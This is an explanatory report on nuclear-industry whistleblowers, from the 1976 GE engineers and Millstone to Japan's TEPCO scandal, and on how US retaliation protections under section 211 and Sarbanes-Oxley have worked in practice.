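GE often accepted the engineers' facts but disputed their significance. For example, it had inspected 20 plants for cracks in the devices that feed water into the reactor and found cracks in six. Its managers answered that none of the devices had failed badly, that operators would notice if one did, and that a repair was available. Whether such cracks are a warning or a routine repair problem depends on how much safety margin remains.

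The engineers' broadest claim, that many small defects add up, was harder to answer. Moeller wrote that a plant could safely have many minor issues unresolved, but only a few that could lead to an unlikely, serious accident, because the cumulative effect of more would be unacceptable. He admitted that nobody had a fully quantitative way to set the limit and that the decision rested largely on engineering judgement, which the committee trusted but the three engineers no longer did.

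Pollard's complaint about the agency's candour also received some support. He had quoted an internal note that members of the advisory committee were "appalled" in 1970 by the electrical layout of Indian Point 2. Moeller did not find that word in the minutes, but he confirmed that the committee had been dissatisfied and that the owner had then made changes. He also recalled a few cases in which NRC staff should have identified a problem earlier, and suggested that some staff preferred not to report a problem until they nearly had a solution. Starbuck described the same habit among company employees.

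In a later GAO survey, almost 97 per cent of the NRC's reviewers thought that plant designs were adequate or more cautious than necessary, but a large majority also said that the agency was missing some important safety items or that lack of time limited their work. Congress did not give nuclear workers statutory protection against retaliation until 1978.

### Doubts about their motives

GE told TIME that the three had never mentioned to managers "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Both accounts may be accurate, because Bridenbaugh's job was to examine particular weaknesses in containments, and he could have raised those without criticizing nuclear power as a whole. Committee to Bridge the Gap's *In Memoriam*, written by his allies after he died in 2025, says that before he resigned he tried to get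 GE, the NRC and the plants' operators to act.

TIME reported that the engineers offered no new arguments at their press conference to explain their change of mind. All three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian group that sought to strengthen human relationships and teach reverence for life. They had decided in December to resign, and planned the announcement with another member, James Burch, president of a group campaigning for the ballot measure. Bridenbaugh acknowledged that the foundation's classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards.

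The planning behind the resignations is good evidence that the engineers wanted to influence an election, which they said openly. It is little evidence of whether reactors were safe, and the engineers had given up well-paid careers to warn of the danger. But the planning made their warning easier to dismiss as campaigning. The warning was mostly a judgement about risk, so nobody could settle it with a document, the way Williams's papers settled what tobacco executives knew. Listeners had to decide whether to trust the engineers.

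### Proposition 15 and the laws passed instead

Proposition 15 would have restricted existing reactors as well as new ones unless two conditions were met. The federal limit of $560 million on compensation for a nuclear accident had to be removed, and two thirds of California's legislature had to vote that reactor safety systems worked and that waste could be stored safely. Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculated that, if fully applied, the measure would have ended nuclear power in the state by June 1987.

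On 2 June, six days before the vote, the legislature passed three milder bills.

| | Proposition 15 | The 1976 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reactors | Reduced to 60 per cent of capacity, then phased out, unless the conditions were met | Exempt, along with those substantially built |
| New reactors | Barred unless the conditions were met | Barred until federal authorities had identified workable ways to reprocess fuel and dispose of waste |
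| Reactor safety | Legislature must confirm that safety systems work | Only a study of building reactors underground |
| Accident compensation | Federal limit must go | Not covered |

Proposition 15 lost on 8 June with 32.5 per cent in favour, according to the official record, *Nuclear Power Plants*. The new laws may have helped defeat it by giving undecided voters a moderate alternative. Its opponents also had about $7 million to spend, while its supporters had $1 million. *California's Proposition 15*, an account by Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility on the winning side, says voters found the measure too drastic and the campaign for it was poorly managed.

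The resignations do not seem to have moved many voters. In a poll that TIME cited in February, supporters of nuclear power outnumbered opponents by more than three to one. Californians then rejected Proposition 15 by two to one, but the two questions were too different for the gap to measure a change of opinion. *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979) surveyed over 1,000 Californian adults and found that most knew very little about nuclear plants. The belief most closely tied to their view of nuclear power was whether radioactive waste would harm future generations. Minor had mentioned waste in his letter, but the engineers' expertise was in controls and containments.

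The case for crediting them with the 1976 laws is also weak. California was already debating the ballot measure when Morris (1975) testified about its effects on the state's power supply in *Possible Effects of Nuclear Initiative on Supply and Use of Electricity*. The legislature therefore had a reason to prepare an alternative before anyone resigned. Four months of publicity may have made the measure look more likely to pass, and a compromise more attractive. But the compromise dealt with waste and didn't address the reactor defects the engineers had testified about.

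The omission helped the laws survive in court. Utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. California argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to close unexpectedly and leave customers with the cost. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the waste law, ruling that states could refuse reactors on economic grounds but could not ban them out of concern for radiation safety. The engineers' evidence about accidents could not, therefore, have legally justified the ban.

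The Committee to Bridge the Gap credits the campaign that the three men joined with producing the waste law, which it says is still in effect. That is a fair claim for the campaign, but the campaign began without the men, so their own contribution is uncertain. The law's practical effect is also uncertain, because rising costs soon stopped utilities across the United States from ordering reactors.

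### Bridenbaugh and the Mark I containment

Bridenbaugh's most specific warning was about the Mark I, the containment GE had designed for its early boiling water reactors. A steel chamber surrounds the reactor, and large pipes lead from it to a ring-shaped tank partly filled with water. If a reactor pipe bursts, steam rushes into the water and condenses, which keeps the pressure down and allows the containment to be smaller and cheaper than the big domes at other plants.

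The burst also drives air into the tank ahead of the steam, and the air can throw the water upwards with great force. The original designers had not allowed for these sudden forces, known as dynamic loads. Bridenbaugh told ABC News, in *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011), that they "could tear the containment apart". He told Today that he had wanted some plants to shut down until engineers finished analysing the problem, and that he left because GE and the utilities refused.

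Regulators had worried about this type of containment for years. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Stephen Hanauer, a senior official at the NRC's predecessor, suggested banning it in the early 1970s. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but wrote in September 1972 that a ban "would generally create more turmoil than I can stand", since the agency had already licensed plants that used it.

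The problem of dynamic loads came to light when GE tested a later design, the Mark III. *Mark I Containment Program Status Report* (Sandford, 1975) was an Iowa utility's reply to a letter about the loads dated 17 April 1975, almost ten months before Bridenbaugh resigned. By that summer, plant owners had begun a joint programme of tests and calculations. As a temporary measure, some plants raised the air pressure around the reactor, which pushed water out of the connecting pipes and reduced the force of a surge. Northern States Power Company, a Minnesota utility, reported in *Letter Dated May 10, 1976 Responding to NRC Requests for Information* (1976) that changes had more than doubled its margin against upward forces. It had discussed the plan in a letter of 6 February, four days after the resignations, so the work had almost certainly begun before the engineers resigned.

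The NRC let the plants keep running during the analysis. It later told Senator Muriel Humphrey that its staff had exempted Mark I plants from its regulations without specifically discussing the exemptions with the commissioners beforehand. Staff could grant an exemption only if they decided it would not endanger the public. The exemptions still support part of Bridenbaugh's complaint, since the plants were operating before their owners had shown that they met the normal requirements.

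The long-term programme ended with the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1980), which covered the forces in the water tank, by then officially classed as an "Unresolved Safety Issue". GE says the agency issued an industry-wide order that year. Owners strengthened the steel structures and fitted quenchers, which release steam into the water more gently. Bridenbaugh had been right that the containments needed strengthening, but he did not get the shutdowns he wanted. His resignation and testimony may have made it harder for the NRC to allow delays to the repairs, though the programme was already under way.

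### Why people remembered the warning after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Three reactors melted down and released radioactive material. Journalists soon found Bridenbaugh, who was retired in California. TIME's *Fukushima Reactor Flaws Were Predicted* gave the impression that he had foreseen the disaster, and NBC Bay Area reported that the three men had feared the reactor might be unstable in an earthquake.

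Bridenbaugh had warned about the violent first moments after a pipe breaks. At Fukushima, the reactors lost cooling for much longer, and pressure, heat and hydrogen built up as the fuel melted. He said that, as far as he knew, the plant's owner had spent heavily to fix the flaws he had identified. He blamed the accident on the earthquake, the tsunami and the Mark I design, which he called "less forgiving" than some others.

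Harold Denton, a senior official at the NRC, the nuclear regulator, made a closer prediction in 1986. He told utility executives that a Mark I had "something like a 90 percent probability" of failing in a severe accident, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The NRC encouraged American owners to install stronger vents to relieve pressure, but did not order all of them to have reliable ones until March 2012, a year after Fukushima.

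## How did nuclear workers get a protected route to the regulator, and has it worked?

No nuclear safety statute would have protected the engineers who resigned in 1976 from dismissal if they had stayed in their jobs and complained. In 1977 the NRC said it could investigate and penalise a company for punishing an employee who raised a safety concern, but could not restore the employee's job or lost pay. Congress gave the Department of Labor the power to do both in 1978 by adding section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, the law that had created the NRC. Congress renumbered it section 211 in 1992.

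### What section 211 protects

*Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates these complaints, contains the current wording. An employer may not dismiss or otherwise penalise employees for reporting an alleged violation of nuclear law to the employer, for refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem, or for testifying about nuclear law to Congress or in an official proceeding. The section also protects anyone who starts an enforcement proceeding, testifies in one or helps with one. Employees lose this protection if they deliberately cause a violation, unless the employer told them to.

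Congress has widened the law twice.

| | 1978 law | After 1992 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Nuclear licence holders, applicants and their contractors | Adds most nuclear contractors of the Energy Department | Adds the Energy Department, the NRC and the NRC's contractors |
| Report made only to the employer | Courts disagreed | Protected | Protected |
| Time to file a complaint | 30 days | 180 days | 180 days |
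| Worker must show that the report was | A motivating factor in the penalty | A contributing factor | A contributing factor |
| Employer must show it would have acted anyway by | The balance of the evidence | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Fresh case in a federal court | No | No | Yes, after a year without a final decision |

Pollard, who resigned from the NRC, belonged to a group of workers that the law did not cover until 2005.

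The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) explains what prompted the 1992 changes. Several appeals courts had protected workers who complained only to their employer, but one had refused. A judge had also thrown out a case about safety violations at Hanford because the worker's employer was a private contractor. Carolyn Larry, who worked for an electricity company in Detroit, won before a judge in 1986 and then waited almost five years for the Secretary of Labor to confirm the result. Since 1992 the Secretary has had to order reinstatement as soon as a judge recommends it, without waiting for the final decision.

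The burden of proof matters most when an employer has more than one reason for a dismissal. Suppose a technician reports a faulty valve in March and loses her job in May, during a round of cuts. She has to show only that the report contributed to the decision, even if saving money was the main reason. The company can still win if it has strong evidence that it would have cut her job anyway, such as a staff ranking from February, before her report. The 1992 amendments also helped employers by requiring the Labor Department to dismiss a complaint without investigating if the worker cannot make a basic case at the start.

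Section 211 also separates the employment dispute from the safety question. The NRC must not delay acting on a serious hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. It also must not treat a finding by the Labor Department that there was no retaliation as evidence that the hazard does not exist.

### Two agencies and long delays

Labor and the NRC agreed in 1982 to divide the work. Labor decides whether the worker should get a job, back pay or damages. OSHA investigates first, either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, and a review board issues the final decision. The NRC deals with the company. It can issue a citation, impose a fine, order changes or, in an extreme case, suspend a licence. The NRC treats retaliation by a senior executive as more serious than by a first-line supervisor.

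The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined this arrangement in *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997). The law gave the Labor Department 30 days to investigate and 90 days to reach a final order. Only 16 per cent of 164 recent investigations had met the 30-day limit, and the average was 128 days. Judges took another 271 days on average to recommend a decision. The final stage had averaged 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, and the department's inspector general had called the office responsible a "burial ground" for cases. By 1996 the department had cleared the backlog and cut that stage to 1.3 years. At the average pace for each stage, a worker would still have waited almost two and a half years, perhaps without a salary and with a lawyer to pay.

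Labor's delays also weakened the NRC's enforcement. Until October 1993 the agency investigated few retaliation complaints itself and usually waited for Labor's final decision before acting. The government has five years to seek a fine, and in some cases that time ran out while the case awaited the Secretary's decision. About a third of the cases that reached the final stage ended in a settlement, but the NRC had no systematic record of settlements, so it might not have noticed a company that repeatedly paid complainants to drop their cases.

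The maximum fine for retaliation was $100,000 a day. An NRC review team wanted to raise it to $500,000, but the agency declined. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought that only closing a plant would really affect its owner. This is plausible, because Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut, had to pay $500,000 a day for replacement electricity when one of its reactors was shut for refuelling.

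Six months later, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997) reported the industry's objections. Managers objected to having the same events investigated twice and said that some workers used complaints to avoid layoffs or poor evaluations. The NRC had found no discrimination in 96 of the 106 cases its investigators closed in fiscal 1996. This could mean that many complaints were weak, or that retaliation is hard to prove. Neither the managers nor their trade association had data on how often workers abused the system. Some managers said they increasingly settled early to keep complaints out of the system.

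### Galatis and the spent fuel at Millstone

In March 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast, was ordering a part for the system that cooled used fuel at Millstone 1, the oldest of the site's three reactors. He looked up how much heat the system had to remove and found that the company had analysed the fuel pool for 8 million BTUs of heat but was putting in 23 million, according to Time's March 1996 cover story, *Nuclear Warriors*.

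Used fuel gives off a lot of heat just after a reactor shuts down, but the heat falls quickly. Older plants like Millstone 1 were therefore supposed to move only a third of their fuel into the pool in normal conditions, and to wait 250 hours before moving all of it. Millstone 1 had moved all its fuel at every refuelling since the early 1970s, sometimes after only 65 hours. According to Time, this saved about two weeks per refuelling, or $7 million at $500,000 a day. If the main cooling system had failed with all the fuel in the pool, the water might have boiled.

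Galatis took the problem to his colleague George Betancourt, a specialist in used fuel, who agreed with him but warned that reporting it to the NRC would make him "dogmeat". Galatis spent the next two years trying to get the company to act. He wrote a memo in June 1992 and filed an internal notice of violation three months later. In 1993 Northeast hired a consultant, Holtec International, which agreed with him. When he threatened to go to the NRC, a vice president, Eric DeBarba, set up a task force on what colleagues called "George's issues". A second consultant also agreed with Galatis. The company then brought in Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who questioned Galatis for four hours about his motives. After reading the technical reports, Partlow also agreed with him and suggested that the company reward him.

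DeBarba told Time that the calculations were too cautious and that there would be time to correct any problem before it became a crisis. He called the dispute a legitimate difference of professional opinion and pointed to a 1977 NRC statement that a plant could move all its fuel if this was "necessary or desirable for operational considerations". That is a reasonable defence of the practice in general, but it does not explain why the company had no analysis showing that this pool could handle the heat.

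Galatis reported the matter to the NRC in April 1994. He waited months, resubmitted his concerns as a list of 16 problems, and then learned that the agency had known about the practice since at least 1987. An NRC investigator discussed his allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent". Galatis says the company marked down his performance evaluation and sent his personnel file to its lawyers. DeBarba said he knew of no harassment.

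Galatis got results only when he went outside the allegation system. In the summer of 1995 an NRC inspector insisted that Northeast apply to change its licence before it moved a full load of fuel again. The application included cooling improvements that Galatis had wanted for three years. On 21 August he and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC to reject the application and suspend the licence for 60 days. Newspapers across New England picked up the story, and members of Congress began to ask questions. The NRC turned down their request and granted the licence change in November, but by then its inspector general was investigating the agency.

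The inspector general's final report, which the NRC dates to 21 December 1995, was embarrassing for the regulator, though it found no evidence of a conspiracy with the company. According to an NRC letter on the findings, the NRC's regional staff had known that Millstone 1 moved all its fuel but not that this conflicted with the plant's safety report, and headquarters had missed chances to check. A protected route to the regulator was of limited use to Galatis because NRC staff already knew about the fuel moves and had not understood that they mattered.

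It is less certain how dangerous the practice was. The NRC later cited Northeast for four violations over the fuel moves and said the company had shown "careless disregard" of requirements. But a technical review in December 1996 had concluded that Millstone 1 could safely move all its fuel, according to the NRC's later answer to the petition. Northeast had planned its cooling improvements by then, so the review does not show that the earlier practice was safe.

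### Three closed reactors and an outside monitor

Northeast shut Millstone 1 in November 1995 to refuel and did not restart it. The company had 100 engineers go through the plant, and they found more than 5,000 items to deal with. On 29 January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list, citing chronic safety concerns and harassment of employees. The company shut Millstone 2 in February and Millstone 3 at the end of March, and the NRC then refused to let any of them restart until it was satisfied.

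The magazine cover therefore came after two of the three reactors had closed and the inspector general had reported. It added to the pressure on the NRC but did not start the process. Galatis deserves more of the credit, especially for the closure of Millstone 1, but he was far from the first person at Northeast to complain. The NRC had fined Northeast over the harassment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faulty instruments at Millstone 3. In 1991 an internal report had warned the chief executive that managers tolerated deliberate breaches of the rules. Without Galatis, some other disclosure might eventually have exposed the same problems.

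According to an internal company document from 1996, quoted by Time, 38 per cent of employees did not trust their management enough to raise concerns willingly, because of a "shoot the messenger" attitude. The law had protected internal reports since 1992, but these employees may still have been holding back concerns.

In October the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) addressed the work environment. It noted that Northeast's own reviews since 1991 had found managers more likely to punish than reward people who raised concerns. Inspectors were now finding so many faults at the three reactors that some employees had probably kept quiet about them. Before restarting any reactor, the company had to produce a plan for handling concerns and pay an NRC-approved outside organisation to monitor it. The monitor could enter the site freely, investigate harassment and survey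 staff, and had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time.

Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants. The firm's contract barred it from working for Northeast for a year after the order ended, so that it would not write favorable reports in the hope of more business. Millstone 3 restarted in July 1998. Six months later, in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, Travers (1999), the NRC's senior manager, recommended ending the monitoring, citing good survey results, thorough handling of concerns and a substantial fall in allegations. In the votes published by the NRC (1999), Commissioner Merrifield agreed, partly because the company planned to have independent outsiders audit its work environment in future. The order ended on 11 March 1999. Millstone 2 restarted that year, but Millstone 1 never did.

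The monitoring probably improved the workplace, since surveys, inspectors and an outside firm all indicated improvement. But the conditions were unusual. Northeast could not sell any electricity from the site until it had satisfied the NRC, which gave it a much stronger reason to change than a fine would have.

The people who had spoken up gained less. Galatis told Time that he would not do it again and believed his nuclear career was over. Northeast had laid off about 100 employees in January 1996 and required those who wanted severance pay to promise not to sue for harassment. Some said the company had chosen them because they had raised concerns. Three years later, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, ordered a fresh review after the agency's inspector general questioned how it had handled those complaints, according to the NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999).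 The agency cited the company in 1999 for three violations involving discrimination against employees. The NRC (1999) explained that it imposed no fine because the company had since improved.

### Allegations and chilling effect letters

The NRC uses the term "allegation" for a report of a safety problem or wrongdoing at a licensed site. Staff in its regional offices and headquarters receive allegations, and a panel decides what to do about each one. The agency rebuilt its allegation programme in the mid-1990s, after its own reviewers concluded in January 1994 that it did not protect workers well enough. It appointed a senior official to oversee allegations and opened a hotline. Galatis had waited four months to hear from an investigator, but the agency now promised to write to each person within 30 days, every six months after that, and again when it had finished.

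In May 1996 the commission also published a policy on what it calls a safety conscious work environment, in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The policy sets out what the NRC expects of companies but is not binding. Some workers complained to GAO that the policy placed no duties on the NRC itself.

The NRC uses chilling effect letters to apply the policy to events at a particular plant. They are named for the silence that spreads when workers see a colleague punished. In the 1990s the NRC sent such a letter after Labor Department investigators had found retaliation, and asked the company what it was doing to reassure other workers. GAO found that the NRC seldom checked the answers and had no plan for companies that received several letters in a short time. The NRC had also rejected its reviewers' proposal to survey plant workers, partly because of the cost. A study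 of Millstone had concluded that ordinary inspectors tended to underestimate how afraid workers were.

The NRC can now send a letter without waiting for a proven case of retaliation. On 13 October 2026 it wrote to Holtec, the firm that backed Galatis in 1993 and now owns the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan. Holtec is trying to restart the plant, which shut in 2022. Three inspectors, including the manager of the NRC's safety culture programme, had examined it between July and September. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), most staff felt free to speak, but people in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise concerns for fear of retaliation. Silence in these departments is worrying because the first buys the reactor's parts and the second checks that work meets the required standard.

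The inspectors found no violation of NRC requirements. The agency asked Holtec to have an independent organisation assess the workplace and to send a plan within 30 days. It did not delay the restart, reasoning that other checks, such as independent verification of the work, would keep the plant safe. Combs (2026), in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, reported that the NRC would also let the company retrieve a fuel assembly that had tipped over. The response was far milder than at Millstone, though the problem also appears much smaller. Holtec has less reason than Northeast had to fix its workplace culture quickly, because its restart does not depend on doing so. The restart was already nearly a year late, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026).

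### What a rising count of allegations means

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from current and former employees and contractors, together with anonymous ones. The counts changed in very different ways at four sites.

| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Vogtle's two new reactors, Georgia | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
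| Saint Lucie, Florida | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Columbia, Washington | 11 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

Palisades had more allegations in the first nine months of 2026 than any other reactor site. The count depends on at least two things, how many problems workers notice and how many of those they take to the NRC, so it is not a reliable measure of danger. At a plant where workers notice 100 problems a year, settle nearly all of them with their managers and report two to the NRC, the count would double if the plant became twice as dangerous. It would also double if workers came to trust the NRC more, or if managers stopped listening and two more workers went to the NRC instead. It might fall to zero if workers were too frightened to report anything.

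The size of the workforce also affects these counts, as do job security, relations with managers and how well workers know the allegation process (NRC, 1997). Vogtle's numbers fell as builders finished the reactors and left. At Palisades, the workforce grew as the plant moved from closure towards restart, so the count would probably have risen even if workers were content.

The NRC has interpreted allegation counts alongside other evidence. At Millstone, its reviewers took an average of 42 allegations a year as a sign that the company's own system for handling concerns was failing, and the NRC saw a later fall as progress because survey results had also improved. For Palisades, the inspectors' interviews are better evidence than the count. The interviews suggest that some workers mistrust their managers, while the allegations suggest that others still trust the NRC enough to contact it. To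 separate these explanations properly, the agency would need to know how many concerns workers raise inside each company. Its staff said in 1997 that they did not have that information.

Retaliation complaints are just as hard to interpret. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #15* lists 142 nuclear cases at the Labor Department against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power company, and only 16 against Northeast Utilities, the owner of Millstone.

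### The overhaul of the NRC

These channels depend on an agency that is changing quickly. Under a 2025 presidential order, the NRC is revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, and it has already reorganised itself and altered its programme for inspecting reactors. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the agency, questioned the scale of these changes in a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make room for the work, and requested every formal objection its staff had filed. Many experienced employees have left the agency since early 2025.

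There is no direct evidence yet that the allegation programme has suffered, and the Palisades letter shows that it could still produce a serious inquiry in October. But a shortage of staff could weaken it. The Palisades inquiry began partly with information from routine inspections and relied on a specialist in workplace culture, and the agency cannot have many such specialists. When the NRC decided to investigate more retaliation complaints in 1996, it soon had too few investigators. If workers now wait longer for an answer, some may stop reporting, and the falling count of allegations could be mistaken for a sign that plants have fewer problems.

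Section 211 has also covered the NRC's own employees since 2005, but a reviewer who objects to a weaker radiation rule has to take the objection to the managers who are trying to finish the rule. Murray and Kaptur's request would bring such objections to Congress, much as Graham brought his doubts about the FDA.

### Sugaoka and the Tokyo Electric scandal

In Japan, the regulator received an insider's warning and handed it to the company. Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American engineer, inspected reactors for General Electric. In 1989 he found cracks in the steam dryer of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), wanted the cracks left out of the inspection record, and Sugaoka said his team edited them out of the inspection video. General Electric laid him off in 1998, and two years later he wrote to the Japanese government.

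Japan had just passed a law to protect nuclear workers who reported violations, after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. Officials nevertheless gave Sugaoka's name to TEPCO and told the company to investigate the matter itself instead of sending their own inspectors. The NRC had similarly let Galatis down when its investigator talked to Northeast, but Galatis could at least petition the agency, and an inspector general with no stake in the plant then examined the agency's conduct. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and no comparable body oversaw it.

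TEPCO denied the problem, and its reactors kept running for two more years. The investigation advanced only when General Electric began to cooperate and supplied information about other inspections. On 29 August 2002 the regulator announced 29 suspected cases of false reporting at 13 TEPCO reactors, including hidden cracks in the steel shrouds around reactor cores. The company's chairman and president resigned. By April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut down for inspections, and Tokyo faced possible power cuts that summer.

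Sugaoka's influence is easier to trace than most insiders', because his letter started the inquiry and nobody outside the industry seems to have known about the cracks. But he had described only one reactor, and the scandal became national because of what his former employer's files contained.

Parliament changed the law within four months. The new law made companies' own inspections a legal duty, required companies to keep records of the results, and raised the penalties for concealment. It also provided for standards to judge whether a reactor with a small crack could safely keep running. Until then, the rules had in effect required old equipment to be as good as new, so an engineer who reported a harmless crack could force a long shutdown. That gave companies a reason to hide even minor damage, and better protection for whistleblowers would not have removed that reason.

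A general Whistleblower Protection Act followed in 2004, after scandals at TEPCO and at food and car companies. It made retaliatory dismissals void but did not penalize employers for them, and it did not cover people who had already left. Since 2022 the Act has also protected former employees who report within a year of leaving, though Sugaoka had waited two years. Parliament added criminal penalties for retaliatory dismissal in 2025.

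## Do bans on retaliation, rewards and limits on gag clauses work?

Section 211 and Japan's 2004 Act are both meant to protect insiders by forbidding employers to punish them. Governments can also pay insiders for information, or stop companies from using contracts to keep insiders quiet. Most research on these tools comes from finance and health care, where fraud leaves court records and sums of money that researchers can count. There are few comparable figures for warnings about physical danger.

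### How often complainants win under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act, which one campaigner for whistleblowers called "the promised land", forbids companies whose shares trade publicly to punish an employee for reporting a suspected fraud or breach of securities law, as long as the suspicion is reasonable. Complaints follow the same route as under section 211, from OSHA to an administrative law judge, with the same burden of proof.

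The early results were very different. Moberly, in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), examined every decision from roughly the Act's first three years, more than 700 of them. OSHA decided 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13 (3.6 per cent). Judges decided another 93 cases, and employees won six (6.5 per cent). Over a similar period at OSHA, nuclear workers won 2.9 per cent of decided cases, and airline workers won 9.8 per cent under a law that Congress had used as the model for Sarbanes-Oxley.

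Most of the cases failed before anyone decided why the company had acted against the employee. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline for complaining. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor that judges thought the Act did not cover, or had reported fraud that was not fraud on shareholders. When OSHA did reach the question of cause, employees won only 10.7 per cent of the time. Judges found for employees in more than half of the few such cases they decided. Moberly concluded that OSHA was asking employees to prove more than the law required.

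Congress dealt with two of these obstacles in 2010 by extending the deadline to 180 days and bringing many subsidiaries under the Act. Employees still rarely win. By June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and rejected 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). OSHA's more recent figures cover 803 Sarbanes-Oxley outcomes in fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | Cases |
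|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 |
| Settled | 156 |
| Dismissed | 466 |
| Withdrawn | 83 |
| Moved to a federal court | 89 |

Employees therefore won 1.9 per cent of the cases that OSHA decided, about half the rate in Moberly's data. But the share that ended in a win or a settlement rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Nuclear workers had two wins and 43 settlements in 159 cases. The value of the settlements is hard to judge because OSHA would not tell Moberly what companies had paid. A settlement may replace two years' salary or be a small sum that costs the company less than a hearing.

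Lawyers who defend companies say that employees lose because their complaints are weak. Some surely are, and companies may settle the strongest ones, which would lower the win rate among the rest. Poor investigation is another explanation. The Labor Department's inspector general audited cases from the year to October 2009 and found that about 80 per cent of investigations lacked at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

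The investigators have since become busier. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, written by lawyers who advise employers, reports that OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new complaints reached 3,352. Complaints per employee rose from about 22 to 29. The Labor Department has proposed moving 38 of the 114 employees to a new office that would handle Sarbanes-Oxley, section 211 and most of the other whistleblower laws that OSHA now enforces.

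The ban may prevent some retaliation even though few employees win their cases. If a company's lawyer warns a manager not to dismiss someone who has reported a fraud, and the manager listens, the law has worked but no complaint reaches OSHA. Moberly warned that his results could not show whether the Act had changed the amount of retaliation. They do show that an employee who has already lost a job cannot count on OSHA to restore it.

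### What *Murray v. UBS* changed

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, although the supervisor had recently given him a strong review. A jury awarded him $903,300.

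An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray needed to prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility towards him for speaking up. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Suppose a manager likes the battery engineer but dismisses them because colleagues are upset about the report on the fires. Under a law like Sarbanes-Oxley, the engineer would now have a case, because the report helped to cause the dismissal even though the manager bore no grudge.

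UBS had argued that if employees did not have to prove intent, innocent employers would be liable for ordinary staffing decisions. The Court answered that a company can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The ruling mattered most in New York, where much of the finance industry is based and where the appeals court had required proof of intent. Two other appeals courts had already ruled that employees did not have to prove it.

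Murray has not benefited from his victory, because the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), over one judge's dissent. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss. The majority said a report must actually help to cause the dismissal. For example, if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower, the report may affect how the dismissal happens without being a reason for it.

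Several other appeals courts had used the wording the Second Circuit rejected, and the same test governs whistleblower claims in a number of industries. SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025) records that the Supreme Court declined on 24 November 2025 to take up the question. Murray had lost his job nearly 14 years earlier.

### Side effects of protection

A court that orders a company to take an employee back cannot make a manager trust that person. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment on this problem. One participant plays a manager who can embezzle money from a third party, and another plays an employee who sees the theft and can report it. The two then play a game in which they decide whether to cooperate.

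Some employees in the experiment had immunity, so the manager could not take their money in revenge. Others had anonymity, so the manager did not know about the report until the cooperation game was over. A manager who cannot punish an employee can still refuse to work with them, and anonymity guards against that. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared similar treatment from their coworkers.

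Protection can also attract false reports. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work has a reason to accuse the company of wrongdoing first. Nuclear managers told GAO that this happened, though they had no figures. In a laboratory experiment, Muehlheusser and colleagues compared protecting people who merely believe there is wrongdoing with protecting only those who have supporting facts. The easier standard produced more truthful reports and more fraudulent ones. Prosecutors in the experiment then had less reason to investigate, which made wrongdoing less risky.

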